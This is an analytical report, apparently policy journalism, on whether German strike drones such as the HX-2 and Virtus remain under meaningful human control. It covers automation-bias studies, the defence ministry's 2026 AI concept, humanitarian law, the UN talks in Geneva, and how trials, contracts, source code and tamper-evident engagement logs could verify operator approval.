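Displays that explain the software's reasoning have produced mixed results. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had 73 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. The software advising them was wrong in 20 percent of cases. An explanatory display made their decisions faster but not more accurate. But when the researchers pooled this result with their earlier experiments, they found that such displays improved accuracy.

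Tatasciore and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with the software, even when it was wrong. Explanations also did not make up for time pressure or a second task, which matters for an operator with several drones waiting. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so a company that measured only speed and user satisfaction would have judged it a success.

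A humanlike interface might make people worse at catching machine errors. In a German bachelor's thesis from 2025, participants chose to strike in 72.4 percent of cases with a humanlike assistant and in 40 percent with a neutral one. The experiment had only 60 participants, so a few people could have changed the result considerably, and a decision to strike is not necessarily a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their larger online group, where participants changed their identification in 67.9 percent of cases when a humanlike robot disagreed and in 65.1 percent when a plain machine did.

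### What could improve scrutiny

Trained crews may do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and may have wanted to finish quickly. Some of the bias in experiments may therefore come from indifference, which is less likely in a soldier who could kill civilians by mistake.

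Real stakes can also give an operator a strong reason to approve. When the operator's unit is under fire, comrades may die if the operator takes too long or rejects a real howitzer. None of these experiments reproduces that pressure.

More time may help too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause more. They may have paused because they had already noticed something, so this does not prove that slowing people down would make them more careful. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment they cite, though it involved planning healthy meals rather than making military decisions.

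Helsing could test the idea by first showing operators the camera image without a label and asking what they see. This would take a few more seconds per target, which would add up with ten drones waiting.

### What a company would have to measure

None of these percentages can be used as the error-catching rate of an HX-2 or Virtus operator. To measure that rate, a manufacturer would have to test trained crews on its own ground station, mixing wrong targets with correct ones without telling the crews which were which. Smith and colleagues' study defines *misuse* as the share of wrong cues that people accept, so the error-catching rate is 100 percent minus misuse. It also measures *disuse*, the share of correct cues that people reject. A company would have to publish both figures, because an operator who rejected every cue would catch every error but also reject every correct cue.

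The figures would need some context:

- how often the software proposes a wrong target
- how well the same crews identify targets without its help
- results for different kinds of error, such as decoys, civilian vehicles and real targets with civilians nearby
- results for different numbers of waiting drones, decision times and hours awake
- results after a long run of correct proposals, when vigilance is likely to be lowest

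The software's error rate matters because it determines how many mistakes reach the operator. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and crews catch 70 percent of the errors, six wrong attacks go ahead. If 100 are wrong and crews catch the same share, 30 go ahead.

A test also needs enough planted errors to support the claimed detection rate. If crews catch all 20 errors in a test, their true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To support a claim of 99 percent, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

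## What German and international rules require

The German defence ministry's public rules set no minimum for how many machine errors an operator must catch and do not require an operator to approve every attack. The ministry promises that people decide on the use of military force, but since April 2026 its rules have allowed a weapon to count as under human control even when nobody takes part in the attack.

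### From the 2020 answer to the 2026 concept

In 2020 the German government said, in reply to a parliamentary question from the Left party, that a person had to decide on, control and answer for the deployment itself, including its limits and conditions. In particular, the decision to use lethal force and the responsibility for it had to remain with a person, according to the reply as quoted by Eckert of the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV.

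The first of these demands is less strict than it sounds. A commander can meet it by deciding on the deployment and its limits, for example by sending drones to a wood with orders to attack only howitzers. The second is stricter, but it does not specify whether one decision may cover several attacks.

The German defence ministry (BMVg) sets out the current standard in its AI concept, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It took effect on 9 April 2026, and the public version largely follows a classified one. According to the concept, Germany has made a political commitment to context-appropriate human judgement and control, a phrase from a declaration that governments issued in Paris in February 2025. The ministry adds that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". People take part in selecting and attacking targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires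 them to. Less interaction may be necessary in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

The distinction between interaction and control is reasonable. An operator who confirms a target without looking properly has interacted with the drone but hardly controlled it. A soldier who restricts a drone to an empty valley for ten minutes has exercised considerable control, even if nobody interacts with it afterwards. But the ministry uses the distinction only to permit less interaction, and does not add that a confirmation can be too hasty to count as control.

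Much therefore depends on the words "whenever possible". If jamming has cut the link to a drone, interaction is impossible. If 50 enemy vehicles are approaching and the link works, an operator could confirm each target, but some vehicles might break through in the meantime. The concept leaves open whether interaction counts as possible in that case.

Eckert rightly concludes that the ministry now interprets human control more broadly than before. The basic promise, however, has hardly changed. In September 2026 a ministry spokesperson told Eckert that the decision to use military force remains with people, which is close to the 2020 wording. The explicit statement that a weapon may sometimes be used without human interaction is new.

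### Duties in the AI concept

The concept also contains duties that could make human control more effective. People must keep control over "critical decisions", and AI must support them rather than decide by itself. Neither the ministry nor Helsing, which uses the same phrase, defines which decisions are critical.

The rules on testing are more concrete. The Bundeswehr has to set accepted error tolerances for its AI systems. High-risk systems also have to pass "zero-failure tests", sets of test cases that the ministry treats as a minimum requirement. Specialists not directly involved in development have to validate each system, and again after changes such as retraining. The ministry also wants tamper-proof logs and a record of every version of the software.

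These rules partly answer Marischka's objection that nobody will be able to trace what Helsing's frequent updates change. If the Bundeswehr applies them strictly, its specialists will be able to compare the versions, but outsiders will not, because the ministry limits security-related information to those who need to know it. But the ministry also wants AI in weapons to adapt relatively often, even during missions, provided that the new version has passed validation. If a new version arrived every week, specialists would have to rely heavily on automated tests.

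Soldiers must also be able to check whether an AI proposal is plausible, and in critical areas they must keep practising without AI so that they can carry on if the enemy disrupts it. These requirements fit the West Point experiment, where poor aircraft recognition probably accounted for most of the missed errors. Commanders are supposed to learn how to permit AI, limit it and answer for it. The officers Hofstetter interviewed had asked for much the same.

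For every decision, the ministry wants a clearly named "responsible person or system component", although a component cannot be held accountable for a mistake. The ministry may only mean that engineers should be able to trace an error to its technical source, because elsewhere in the concept it places responsibility for violations of humanitarian law on people.

BMVg also requires the use of AI to agree with the values and principles of Innere Führung. But it adds that moral preferences change in times of crisis and conflict, and that the Bundeswehr must keep reviewing its ethical principles and adapt them if necessary, partly because it may face an enemy whose conduct is incompatible with German values. Brünjes made a similar exception for a full-scale war with Russia or China. Both statements allow for a looser standard in the war for which Germany is buying the drones. The reformers behind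 Innere Führung, by contrast, wanted a soldier's conscience to hold under that kind of pressure.

Many of these duties are still plans, and the ministry has yet to set up some of the offices and procedures that the concept says it needs, such as risk management for AI. The ministry also says that the guiding aim is to make responsible use of AI possible without substantially restricting or delaying it. European law adds little because the EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

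### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The German government says it rejects fully autonomous weapons. Its reply to questions from the far-right party AfD, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), distinguishes three groups: weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government wants an international ban on the last group and international rules for weapons with autonomous functions.

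The scope of the promised ban depends on the definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the usual term in international talks. The ministry's AI concept sets two conditions. The weapon must pass a demanding test for autonomy, which includes learning without human influence, and its main purpose must be to use lethal force solely against people. The second condition alone would exclude an HX-2 that found and attacked howitzers without anyone's approval, because the drone is meant to destroy vehicles and guns. Hardly any existing weapon would meet both conditions, so the government gives up very little by rejecting such weapons.

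The Bundestag's research service uses a much broader definition. Its paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) states that most people understand a lethal autonomous weapon to be one that, once activated, searches for, selects and attacks targets without a human directly steering or confirming each attack. The same unsupervised HX-2 would meet this definition. If the drones could attack without confirmation, a politician using the narrower definition could therefore truthfully deny that Germany was buying autonomous weapons, and a critic using the broader one could truthfully say that it was.

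### Ships, suppressive fire and swarms

Eckert asked the ministry for cases in which a weapon could act by itself. The ministry's first example was a ship's defence system that, after a person has released it, attacks incoming missiles, drones or attack boats on its own. The second was the rescue of isolated soldiers. The ministry said that suppressive fire against enemy positions, which keeps enemy soldiers under cover so that they cannot shoot, could then take place without further human interaction.

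The ship is the easier case to justify, because a missile leaves the crew only seconds to react and there are usually few civilians nearby. But the example also includes attack boats, which may have people on board, so the ship could be firing on people as well as machines.

Suppressive fire goes further because it is aimed at places on land where people are. The ministry can point out that the isolated soldiers may die if the fire comes too late. A person may also have chosen the enemy positions beforehand. But a family could be in the cellar of the next house, and Eckert's account of the example does not include how long the human release remains valid or who checks the surroundings again.

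Neither example is a strike drone, and the ministry has not said that it would use the HX-2 or the Virtus in this way. But the principle could easily be extended to them, since a commander could release ten drones at launch just as a ship's captain releases a defence system. Eckert also asked which decisions in the kill chain a person must make. The spokesperson left this open and said the ministry could not make a general statement about what human control means in concrete terms.

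The German government was no more specific about drone swarms. The AfD had asked whether Germany's defences would become less effective if so many drones attacked that significant human control was no longer possible. The government replied that there was no such danger, because the Bundeswehr always uses AI in accordance with laws, regulations and rules of engagement. This does not answer the question, because a rule requiring approval for each interception could be lawful and still too slow. Removing that requirement could make the defences fast enough, but would need a justification. When the AfD asked who would be responsible if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, the government said only that a legal assessment depends on the individual case.

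### Humanitarian law and the five criteria

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons whatever German policy calls them. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions. In the case of the howitzer at the edge of the wood, the attacker must make sure that it is a howitzer, weigh the advantage of destroying it against the danger to the people in the farmhouse, and choose a time or angle of attack that reduces this danger.

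Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This rule is hard to apply to a drone that has lost its link, because the operator can no longer tell what is happening at the target. The operator might therefore break no rule during the final approach, and the legal question becomes whether it was reasonable to approve an attack that nobody could stop.

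Nicole Gohlke, a Left party member of the Bundestag, commissioned the research service's paper on human control, which the service completed on 6 November 2026. The paper does not represent parliament's view. In it, the service examines when a person's part in an attack amounts to effective and legally sufficient control, and lists five criteria that participants in the debate have proposed. These criteria can be applied to the HX-2 as Helsing describes it.

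| Criterion | The HX-2 as described |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system | Operators train on a simulator, but Helsing has not explained in public how the drone uses "context" to recognise a target |
| Predictability | The rule for a lost link is clear; which shape in the wood the software will propose is harder to foresee |
| Monitoring | Possible while the link works |
| Effective intervention | Possible before approval; doubtful in the last seconds and impossible once the link has failed |
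| Attributable responsibility | A log could name the operator, but the software may have caused the error |

The drone does worst on effective intervention, the ability to stop an attack that is already under way. The ministry's concept does not include this ability in its conditions for human control, which require people to understand a weapon, test it, limit its mission and take responsibility for it.

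The paper ends with two special cases, lost links and swarms. A swarm mainly makes the monitoring criterion harder to meet, even when every link works, because one operator has to divide their attention among many drones.

### Two readings of the research paper

The paper became public on 24 November 2026, while a German brigade was testing the HX-2 and the Virtus in Lithuania. Journalists disagreed about what it meant for the drones. Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen*, a news agency's summary of a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, presents the paper as a warning. According to this account, launching a weapon and defining its target is not sufficient control, and humanitarian law permits the use of drones that can attack without a data link only to a very limited extent, for example in remote deserts or on the high seas.

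Thomas Wiegold, a journalist who specialises in the Bundeswehr, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Wiegold (2026) points out in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* that the 23-page Bundestag study deals with lethal autonomous weapons in general and not primarily with strike drones. The Bundeswehr's drones seem comparatively unproblematic to him because a person still monitors how the software finds and assigns targets. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich and a former adviser in the UN talks, agrees that the drones raise no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. Wiegold discloses that he and Sauer host a podcast together.

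The passages that Wiegold quotes support much of this. The researchers write that losing the ability to intervene does not in itself make human control meaningless. They report several proposed conditions for such cases:

- The weapon attacks one specific target that people identified beforehand, not anything that matches a general profile.
- The area and the time in which it acts alone are extremely small.
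- It switches itself off or returns when the time runs out or it leaves the area.
- Its behaviour remains predictable even if a sensor fails.

People must also be able to predict with sufficient certainty what will happen in the area and establish before the attack that it will probably comply with the law.

An HX-2 that loses its link after approval meets the first condition, because an operator has confirmed one particular howitzer. The time without a link is also short, about half a minute if the link fails two kilometres from the target. It is less clear that the drone meets the third condition, because Helsing has not described anything that would stop it after approval if the target drove out of the approved area. The outcome is easier to predict in an open field that civilians have left than at the edge of a Lithuanian village.

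The two readings therefore partly concern different drones. Wiegold is largely right about the HX-2 as Helsing describes it, with a confirmed target and a short final approach. The warning applies to a drone that is launched with a general target description and then searches without a link. Brünjes has said that the HX-2 could technically do this, so either reading could apply to it, depending on its software settings. Wiegold's excerpts leave out the statement most relevant to such a search, that launching a weapon and defining its target is not enough.

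Gohlke says in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law* (Monroy, 2026) that anyone who buys drones able to attack without a radio link knowingly accepts breaches of international law. But according to the paper, such attacks are possible in principle under strict conditions.

Monroy also reports that the researchers are stricter about earlier steps in the kill chain. They write that software cannot currently identify and select targets lawfully without human intervention, because deciding whether a person or object is a legitimate target requires understanding the context. This matters more for targeting software such as Clarity than for the last seconds of a drone's flight.

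Even this requirement may not last. The researchers conclude, in a passage Wiegold quotes, that the necessary degree of human intervention depends mainly on the state of technology and the particular weapon's capability. The law does not prescribe which decisions a person must take part in. If a manufacturer could show that its software distinguished howitzers from trailers more reliably than soldiers do, it could argue that the law required less intervention from them.

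In press coverage, Monroy wrongly credits the researchers with the view that air combat and operations at sea may need less human interaction. The wording comes from the ministry's concept, which the researchers discuss in a separate section, so it is not an independent endorsement of the ministry's exception.

### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could set a clearer rule, but none exists. The main forum for talks is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group worked on elements of a framework for autonomous weapons. Researchers describe a two-part approach in these talks. States would ban weapons that pose an unacceptable risk, including unpredictable ones and those that directly target people, and would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use for the rest. An anti-tank strike drone would probably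 be limited rather than banned.

The group agreed on a non-binding text in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Fersen (2026) reports in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording into the night. Nicole van Rooijen, who leads the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said negotiators had considerably diluted three years of work in the last few hours, including the definition of an autonomous weapon and the safeguards for civilians. According to Monroy's summary, the definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without needing human involvement. It does not require the weapon to learn, so it is broader in this respect than the German ministry's definition.

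The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide what would follow. Monroy reports that it ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, and Wiegold also writes that the talks failed. The September text therefore remains a description that states agreed on, and existing humanitarian law continues to apply.

Germany has asked for rules in Geneva and, together with France, wants all member states to commit to certain measures that ensure human control. According to Eckert, Germany also argued there that a person does not need to control a weapon directly at all times. A treaty on German terms might therefore have left a drone like the HX-2 largely unaffected.

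In the week the conference ended, the legal scholar Christian Marxsen (2026) argued in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that AI in weapons raises fundamental questions that neither international nor constitutional law has settled. States have failed to ban fully autonomous weapons or to agree on a convention regulating AI in other weapons. The debate now centres on "relevant human control", a term whose limits are still unclear. Marxsen concludes that Germany should therefore campaign intensively for international rules.

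The point about the unclear term is convincing, and the problem is old. In *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) found broad agreement that people must play a decisive role in killing, but no clarity about how to put this into practice. Five years later, the ministry acknowledges in its concept that there is still no common international understanding. Marxsen's remedy is less promising in the short term because the United States and Russia oppose it. Germany could, however, define the term more precisely for its own forces.

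The ministry acknowledges that constitutional requirements, including the protection of human dignity, bind the armed forces when they use AI, as in everything else they do. Parliament also has some influence, because every armed deployment of the Bundeswehr needs its mandate. The Bundesregierung says that these mandates set the framework for a deployment, so members of parliament could ask before they vote whether drones may attack without individual approval.

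### An attack that nobody approves

Suppose a manufacturer sold the Bundeswehr strike drones that attack without waiting for confirmation. A commander sends ten of them into an area five kilometres across for 40 minutes, with orders to attack only howitzers. They find and attack three guns without anyone seeing the targets beforehand. This attack could meet all nine conditions under which, according to BMVg's concept, Germany and France consider human judgement and control assured.

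| People must ... | How the attack could meet the condition |
|---|---|
| have appropriate training | The commander and crew have completed a course on the drone |
| understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it | The course covers decoys, bad weather and jamming |
| be able to evaluate and monitor its reliability | They know the test results and review earlier strikes |
| set and validate the rules for its use | The order permits attacks on howitzers only |
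| define the mission precisely | The order fixes the goal, type of target, area and duration |
| ensure that it is reliable, predictable and secure | The Bundeswehr has tested and certified it |
| carry out a legal weapons review | Lawyers have approved it before its introduction |
| take responsibility for its use and for violations of the law | The commander answers for the order |
| use it only within a responsible chain of command | The order comes from an authorised superior |

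The attack could still be unlawful. The commander would have to show that the drones could tell a howitzer from a trailer and that the danger to civilians was acceptable, which would be difficult near a village. The ministry also presents its nine conditions only as examples, and it expects human interaction whenever possible. If the radio link worked, a strict superior could reject the plan for that reason alone. But in a heavily jammed area with few civilians, the commander would have a good case under the ministry's rules.

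Some companies promise more than this in their slogans. Papperger's assurance that a human takes the final decision in every Rheinmetall system would be false for such a drone, unless the launch counted as the final decision. Scherf's statement that no machine makes a decision for itself would be even harder to defend. But Stark's "option" of manual confirmation would be compatible with the German standard whether or not anyone used it. So would Quantum Systems' promise that "meaningful human control remains essential", because the company does not say what makes control meaningful.

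Helsing's confirmation step and lost-link rule go beyond the ministry's nine conditions, and the company deserves some credit for this. But Helsing could remove the confirmation step from a later version and still correctly tell the Bundeswehr that the drone can meet Germany's conditions for human control. To prevent that, Germany would have to write the step into the contract or the orders for using the drone.

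## How the claims could be checked

Even if Germany wrote the confirmation step into the drone contracts, someone would still have to check that the delivered drones had it and that soldiers used it properly. The table lists seven kinds of check that could help and shows which of the five questions about an attack each could answer: who selects the target, who approves the attack, whether someone can cancel it, what happens if the link to the drone is lost, and who is responsible for errors.

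| Check | What it examines | Who sees the result | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military trials | Whether the drone hits its targets and how crews use it | The Bundeswehr and the manufacturer; the public gets a summary | Approval, cancellation and lost link, if the trial includes them |
| Qualification | Whether the whole system is fit for service | The Bundeswehr and the manufacturer | Cancellation and lost link, for the version tested |
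| Weapons review | Whether international law would forbid the weapon's use | The defence ministry | Whether the rules for approval and lost link are lawful |
| Contract terms | What the manufacturer has to deliver | Both parties, and parliament in part | Whether the drone must wait for approval; which errors the manufacturer answers for |
| Source code | What the software can do | Whoever the contract admits | Approval, cancellation and lost link, as designed |
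| Engagement logs | What happened in a particular attack | The Bundeswehr, and any inspectors it admits | Approval, cancellation and lost link in that attack; evidence on selection and errors |
| Parliamentary oversight | Spending, progress and deployments | Members of parliament, often in confidence | Nothing directly, but members can demand the other checks |

### The live-warhead trials

The Bundeswehr tested Stark's Virtus and Helsing's HX-2 drones with live warheads in 2026. Virtus completed its trials at the end of August and HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The procurement office mentions only the November week in its statement in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026).

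Much of the testing took place at Meppen in north-western Germany, where the Bundeswehr's test centre for weapons and ammunition has a range of about 200 square kilometres. The drones had to hit set targets reliably, and their warheads had to detonate properly and have the intended effect. Both drones passed. Höller notes that the office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit.

The published criteria did not include human control. The office mentions the operator only in a general description of loitering munitions, which attack "after a decision by the operator". Since the drones flew at set targets, the operators probably had no wrong proposals to reject. The result shows that the final approach and the warhead work, as a live-warhead trial is meant to, but it does not answer any of the five questions.

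The missing numbers matter because small trials give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. DroneXL (2026) reports that in October 2025 all 17 HX-2 test flights in German trials succeeded, while the Virtus missed in all four of its attempts in trials with British and German forces. At the 95 percent confidence level, 17 successes out of 17 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 84 percent, and four misses out of four are compatible with a true hit rate as high as 53 percent. After winning its contract, Stark wrote that the Virtus had demonstrated its "performance, accuracy and reliability" in extensive joint testing. The company may have meant other tests, but outsiders cannot judge the claim without the figures.

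### The exercise in Lithuania

The army moved on to tactical trials within days of the announcement. Wiegold (2026) reports in *Bundeswehr testet taktischen Einsatz von Kamikaze-Drohnen an der NATO-Nordostflanke* that the armoured brigade in Lithuania used about 100 drones from the two companies in its exercise Freedom Shield II. The training area lies south of Vilnius, near the border with Belarus. Most of the drones carried plaster instead of explosives. The Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) describes the exercise as two-sided, with one group of soldiers playing the enemy.

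Such an exercise tests human control better than a firing range does, because the other side can move, hide, jam the radio and set up decoys. The brigade could put a farm trailer under netting and count how many operators approve an attack on it. It could order drones to break off ten, five and three seconds before impact to find out how late an attack can still be cancelled. It could also cut the link before approval to see whether the drones turn back. If all 100 turned back, the true rate would be at least 97 percent at the same confidence level. It is unclear whether the brigade measured any of this.

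### Qualification

The live-warhead trials were one part of qualification, in which the Bundeswehr determines whether the whole system is fit for service. In late October the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that both drones were weeks from technical qualification, according to Großwald's *HX-2 and Virtus Loitering Munitions Weeks From Qualification* (2026). Qualification was still under way on 19 November.

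Qualification also examines how the system's components work together, so it is well suited to testing cancellation and the lost-link rule, which both depend on the drone, the radio and the ground station. The procurement office's statement does not list the tests a drone has to pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether cancellation and the lost-link rule are tested.

Even a demanding qualification covers only the version that the Bundeswehr tested. The contracts contain an innovation clause that the ministry wants to use to keep the drones' technology up to date for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). If the specialists who validate each update repeat only the accuracy tests, they could miss a change to the confirmation step.

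DroneXL reports that the Bundeswehr has also had both drones modified, so its versions differ from those in Ukraine. Trials and combat in Ukraine are therefore only a partial guide to the German drones.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In Germany the defence ministry, which is also the customer, carries out this weapons review. The treaty does not require the ministry to publish the result, and the procurement office's statement on the live-warhead trials does not mention the review.

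A review covers the weapon's expected use, not individual attacks. An HX-2 that waits for an operator to confirm a tank should pass without much difficulty, since it is a guided anti-tank weapon with a camera. The same drone without the confirmation step is a harder case, and a review of the version with that step would be of little use in assessing it.

The reviewers would therefore need to specify which software settings they had examined, how long and over what area the drone may fly without a link, and which changes require a new review. The ministry could publish that list without revealing how the drone recognises a tank. The public could then see whether the lawyers had approved a drone that must wait for an operator's permission to attack or one that may also attack without it. The list would not show whether operators look at the image properly or determine who answers for a particular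 error.

### The contracts and the budget committee

The Bundestag's budget committee approved the first two contracts on 25 February 2026. Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) puts them at €268 million each. The ministry had planned for potential totals of €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, but the committee capped the framework at €1 billion per company. It also required fresh approval for anything beyond that and reports from the ministry on future spending. According to DroneXL, lawmakers feared "billions in de facto budget commitments" without parliamentary control.

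The government can cancel if a drone fails its qualification tests. The Bundestag also allows series purchases only after a drone has passed, so the firm orders so far cover only the drones needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), which cites hartpunkt. Stark expects to deliver several thousand drones within two years of qualification. Until the ministry places series orders, both companies have a strong reason to accept further conditions.

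A third framework followed on 15 April, probably for Rheinmetall. Defensemirror.com Bureau's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026) puts its limit at almost €2.4 billion and its first order at almost €300 million. Rheinmetall's FV-014 drone will go through qualification later than the other two because the Bundeswehr bought it later.

The reported conditions concern money, progress and technical maturity, not human control. This is consistent with the IMI's complaint before the February vote that the public was debating whether the drones worked and hardly discussing whether Germany should buy attack drones at all.

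Lawmakers worried about Peter Thiel's stake in Stark obtained a written commitment from the company that he had no access to its operations. Pistorius and the Social Democrats' defence budget expert, Andreas Schwarz, said they were satisfied with this. Lawmakers could ask for an equally explicit commitment on human control, such as: "The software cannot begin the final attack until an operator has confirmed that particular target. Any change to this rule requires the ministry's written consent and a new test." Another clause could state which software errors the manufacturer is responsible for, a subject the companies avoid in public.

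Parliament will have more chances to ask, because it must agree again once the spending cap is reached. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* calls this "control-by-instalment". However, members do not always get full information. The committee votes on defence contracts worth more than €25 million. A Bundestag agenda shows that the papers for one of these, an IT contract, carried the lowest German secrecy marking. Resilience Media reports that the number of drones was blacked out in the drone papers the Financial Times obtained. Before the vote on the third framework, members had heard neither prices nor quantities, the left-wing newspaper junge Welt reported, citing Der Spiegel. They may have received the figures later or in confidence. But if even the number of drones is hard to obtain, members are unlikely to learn the rules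 in the software unless they ask for them specifically.

### Source code and MissionOSBw

The AfD asked the government whether the Bundeswehr requires manufacturers such as Helsing and Rheinmetall to disclose their source code to rule out hidden functions. The government replied only that its contracts include provisions for key technologies. It did not say whether the Bundeswehr can read the HX-2's code. It also said that it uses contracts to influence how companies train AI software for the Bundeswehr, but gave no details.

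In November 2026 Helsing did hand over source code to the procurement office, but for a different product, MissionOSBw (Mission Operating System Bundeswehr), which is meant to connect uncrewed combat aircraft with sensors and other equipment. It is the core of a research project worth more than €220 million, which the budget committee approved in July. The project includes two experimental aircraft and two ground control stations. According to CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026), the state holds the code, and the Bundeswehr can use, adapt and develop it for future weapons. The project calls this "Government Open Source Software", though the term here means access for the state rather than the public.

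The handover makes the Bundeswehr less dependent on Helsing for future combat aircraft. The MissionOSBw code does not show anything about the HX-2, including whether it can attack without approval, because the HX-2's confirmation step and lost-link rule are in separate software for the drone and its ground station. Clarity is also a separate product.

The code may not fully show how the combat aircraft works. Companies can develop modules for MissionOSBw separately, including ones for autonomous functions, and add them later. The part that decides what to attack could therefore be in a module whose code the state does not have. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) describes the handover as the first release, and the developers will continue to change the software.

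With access to the HX-2's code, a programmer could check whether the drone can start its dive without the operator's confirmation. The confirmation step is probably an ordinary rule, such as "do not start the dive unless the operator has confirmed this target". The programmer would trace every route to the dive command and check whether any of them avoids the rule. The same method would work for the abort command and for the drone's response to a lost link.

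Inspectors could not check target recognition by reading the code, because the software learns from examples and stores what it has learned in a huge set of numbers that nobody can read like a rule. They would have to test it with images of howitzers, trailers and decoys. They would also have to check that the drones in the depot run the code they had examined, for example by building the program themselves and comparing it with the installed version.

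### What an engagement record should contain

Checking how people use a drone requires records of real attacks or exercises, because the code shows only what the drone can do. The name and decision that Clarity is supposed to store don't show whether someone approved an attack carefully or by reflex. The invented record below, for the howitzer at the edge of the wood, contains more. In it, a strike drone is circling near the target, and a reconnaissance drone with its own radio link is watching from further away.

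| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Software version 4.2, confirmation required; an analyst has reported a howitzer |
| 14:03:10 | The screen shows the strike drone's image, stored with this record; machine label "howitzer", confidence 91 percent; link working |
| 14:03:17 | The operator enlarges the area around the farmhouse |
| 14:03:26 | The operator opens the reconnaissance drone's image |
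| 14:03:41 | The operator approves the attack; the drone is 1,900 m from the target |
| 14:03:58 | The link to the strike drone fails, with about 860 m to go |
| 14:04:01 | The operator sends an order to cancel; the drone does not acknowledge it |
| 14:04:12 | Impact, filmed by the reconnaissance drone |
| 14:09:30 | Outcome: howitzer destroyed, one person injured beside it |

The operator had the image for 31 seconds before approving the attack, and in that time checked the farmhouse and looked at a second source. Twenty seconds after approving, the operator tried to cancel, presumably after seeing someone walk up to the gun in the reconnaissance drone's image. The attacking drone was still 11 seconds from impact, so the cancellation might have worked if the link had held. An investigator would have little reason to accuse this operator of carelessness, and it would be more useful to ask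 whether it was right to approve an attack from nearly two kilometres away when jamming was likely.

Suppose instead that the operator approved the attack at 14:03:11, one second after the image appeared, without enlarging anything or opening the second image, and had approved nine other targets in the previous minute. This looks like a reflex, but the howitzer might still have been destroyed. A log with only the operator's name, the word "approved" and the result would then be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know when the image appeared and what the operator did before approving.

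Even so, a single decision time can be misleading. An operator who had watched the gun for ten minutes on the reconnaissance video might need only a second to recognise it, so the record should include the earlier steps. Another operator might take 31 seconds because someone was talking on the radio. Comparing many records is more reliable. If an operator takes one second whether the software reports 95 or 55 percent confidence, and never refuses a target, the operator is probably not using the image to decide.

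Such a record is enough to answer the questions about approval, cancellation and the lost link for one attack. It also shows who or what first classified the shape as a howitzer. It can help establish who is at fault, but a court or a superior still has to decide that.

The record has a gap because a strike drone destroys itself and any data on board. In the example, nobody can find out what its camera captured in the last 14 seconds, when no person could influence the attack. The reconnaissance drone filmed the impact, but its footage cannot show whether the strike drone's software switched to another object on the way.

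### Making changes visible

After an attack goes wrong, people in the unit or at the manufacturer may be tempted to alter the log. No log is completely tamper-proof, but a tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. A common method is to give each entry a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

If someone changes the time of the hasty approval from 14:03:11 to 14:03:41, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If the person calculates a new fingerprint, the next entry no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with full access could recalculate the whole chain. To prevent this, the Bundeswehr could regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an office outside its control, such as one in parliament. The fingerprint does not reveal what the entries contain, so depositing it would not give away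 any secrets.

The method cannot correct false entries. If the software logs an image as displayed while the operator's screen is frozen, the fingerprint will protect the false entry. The method also cannot reveal an attack that nobody logged. Unlogged attacks are easier to detect with strike drones than with guns, because the army can number each drone and each one is gone after its attack. An inspector could compare the records with the drones missing from the depot.

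### Secrecy and outside inspectors

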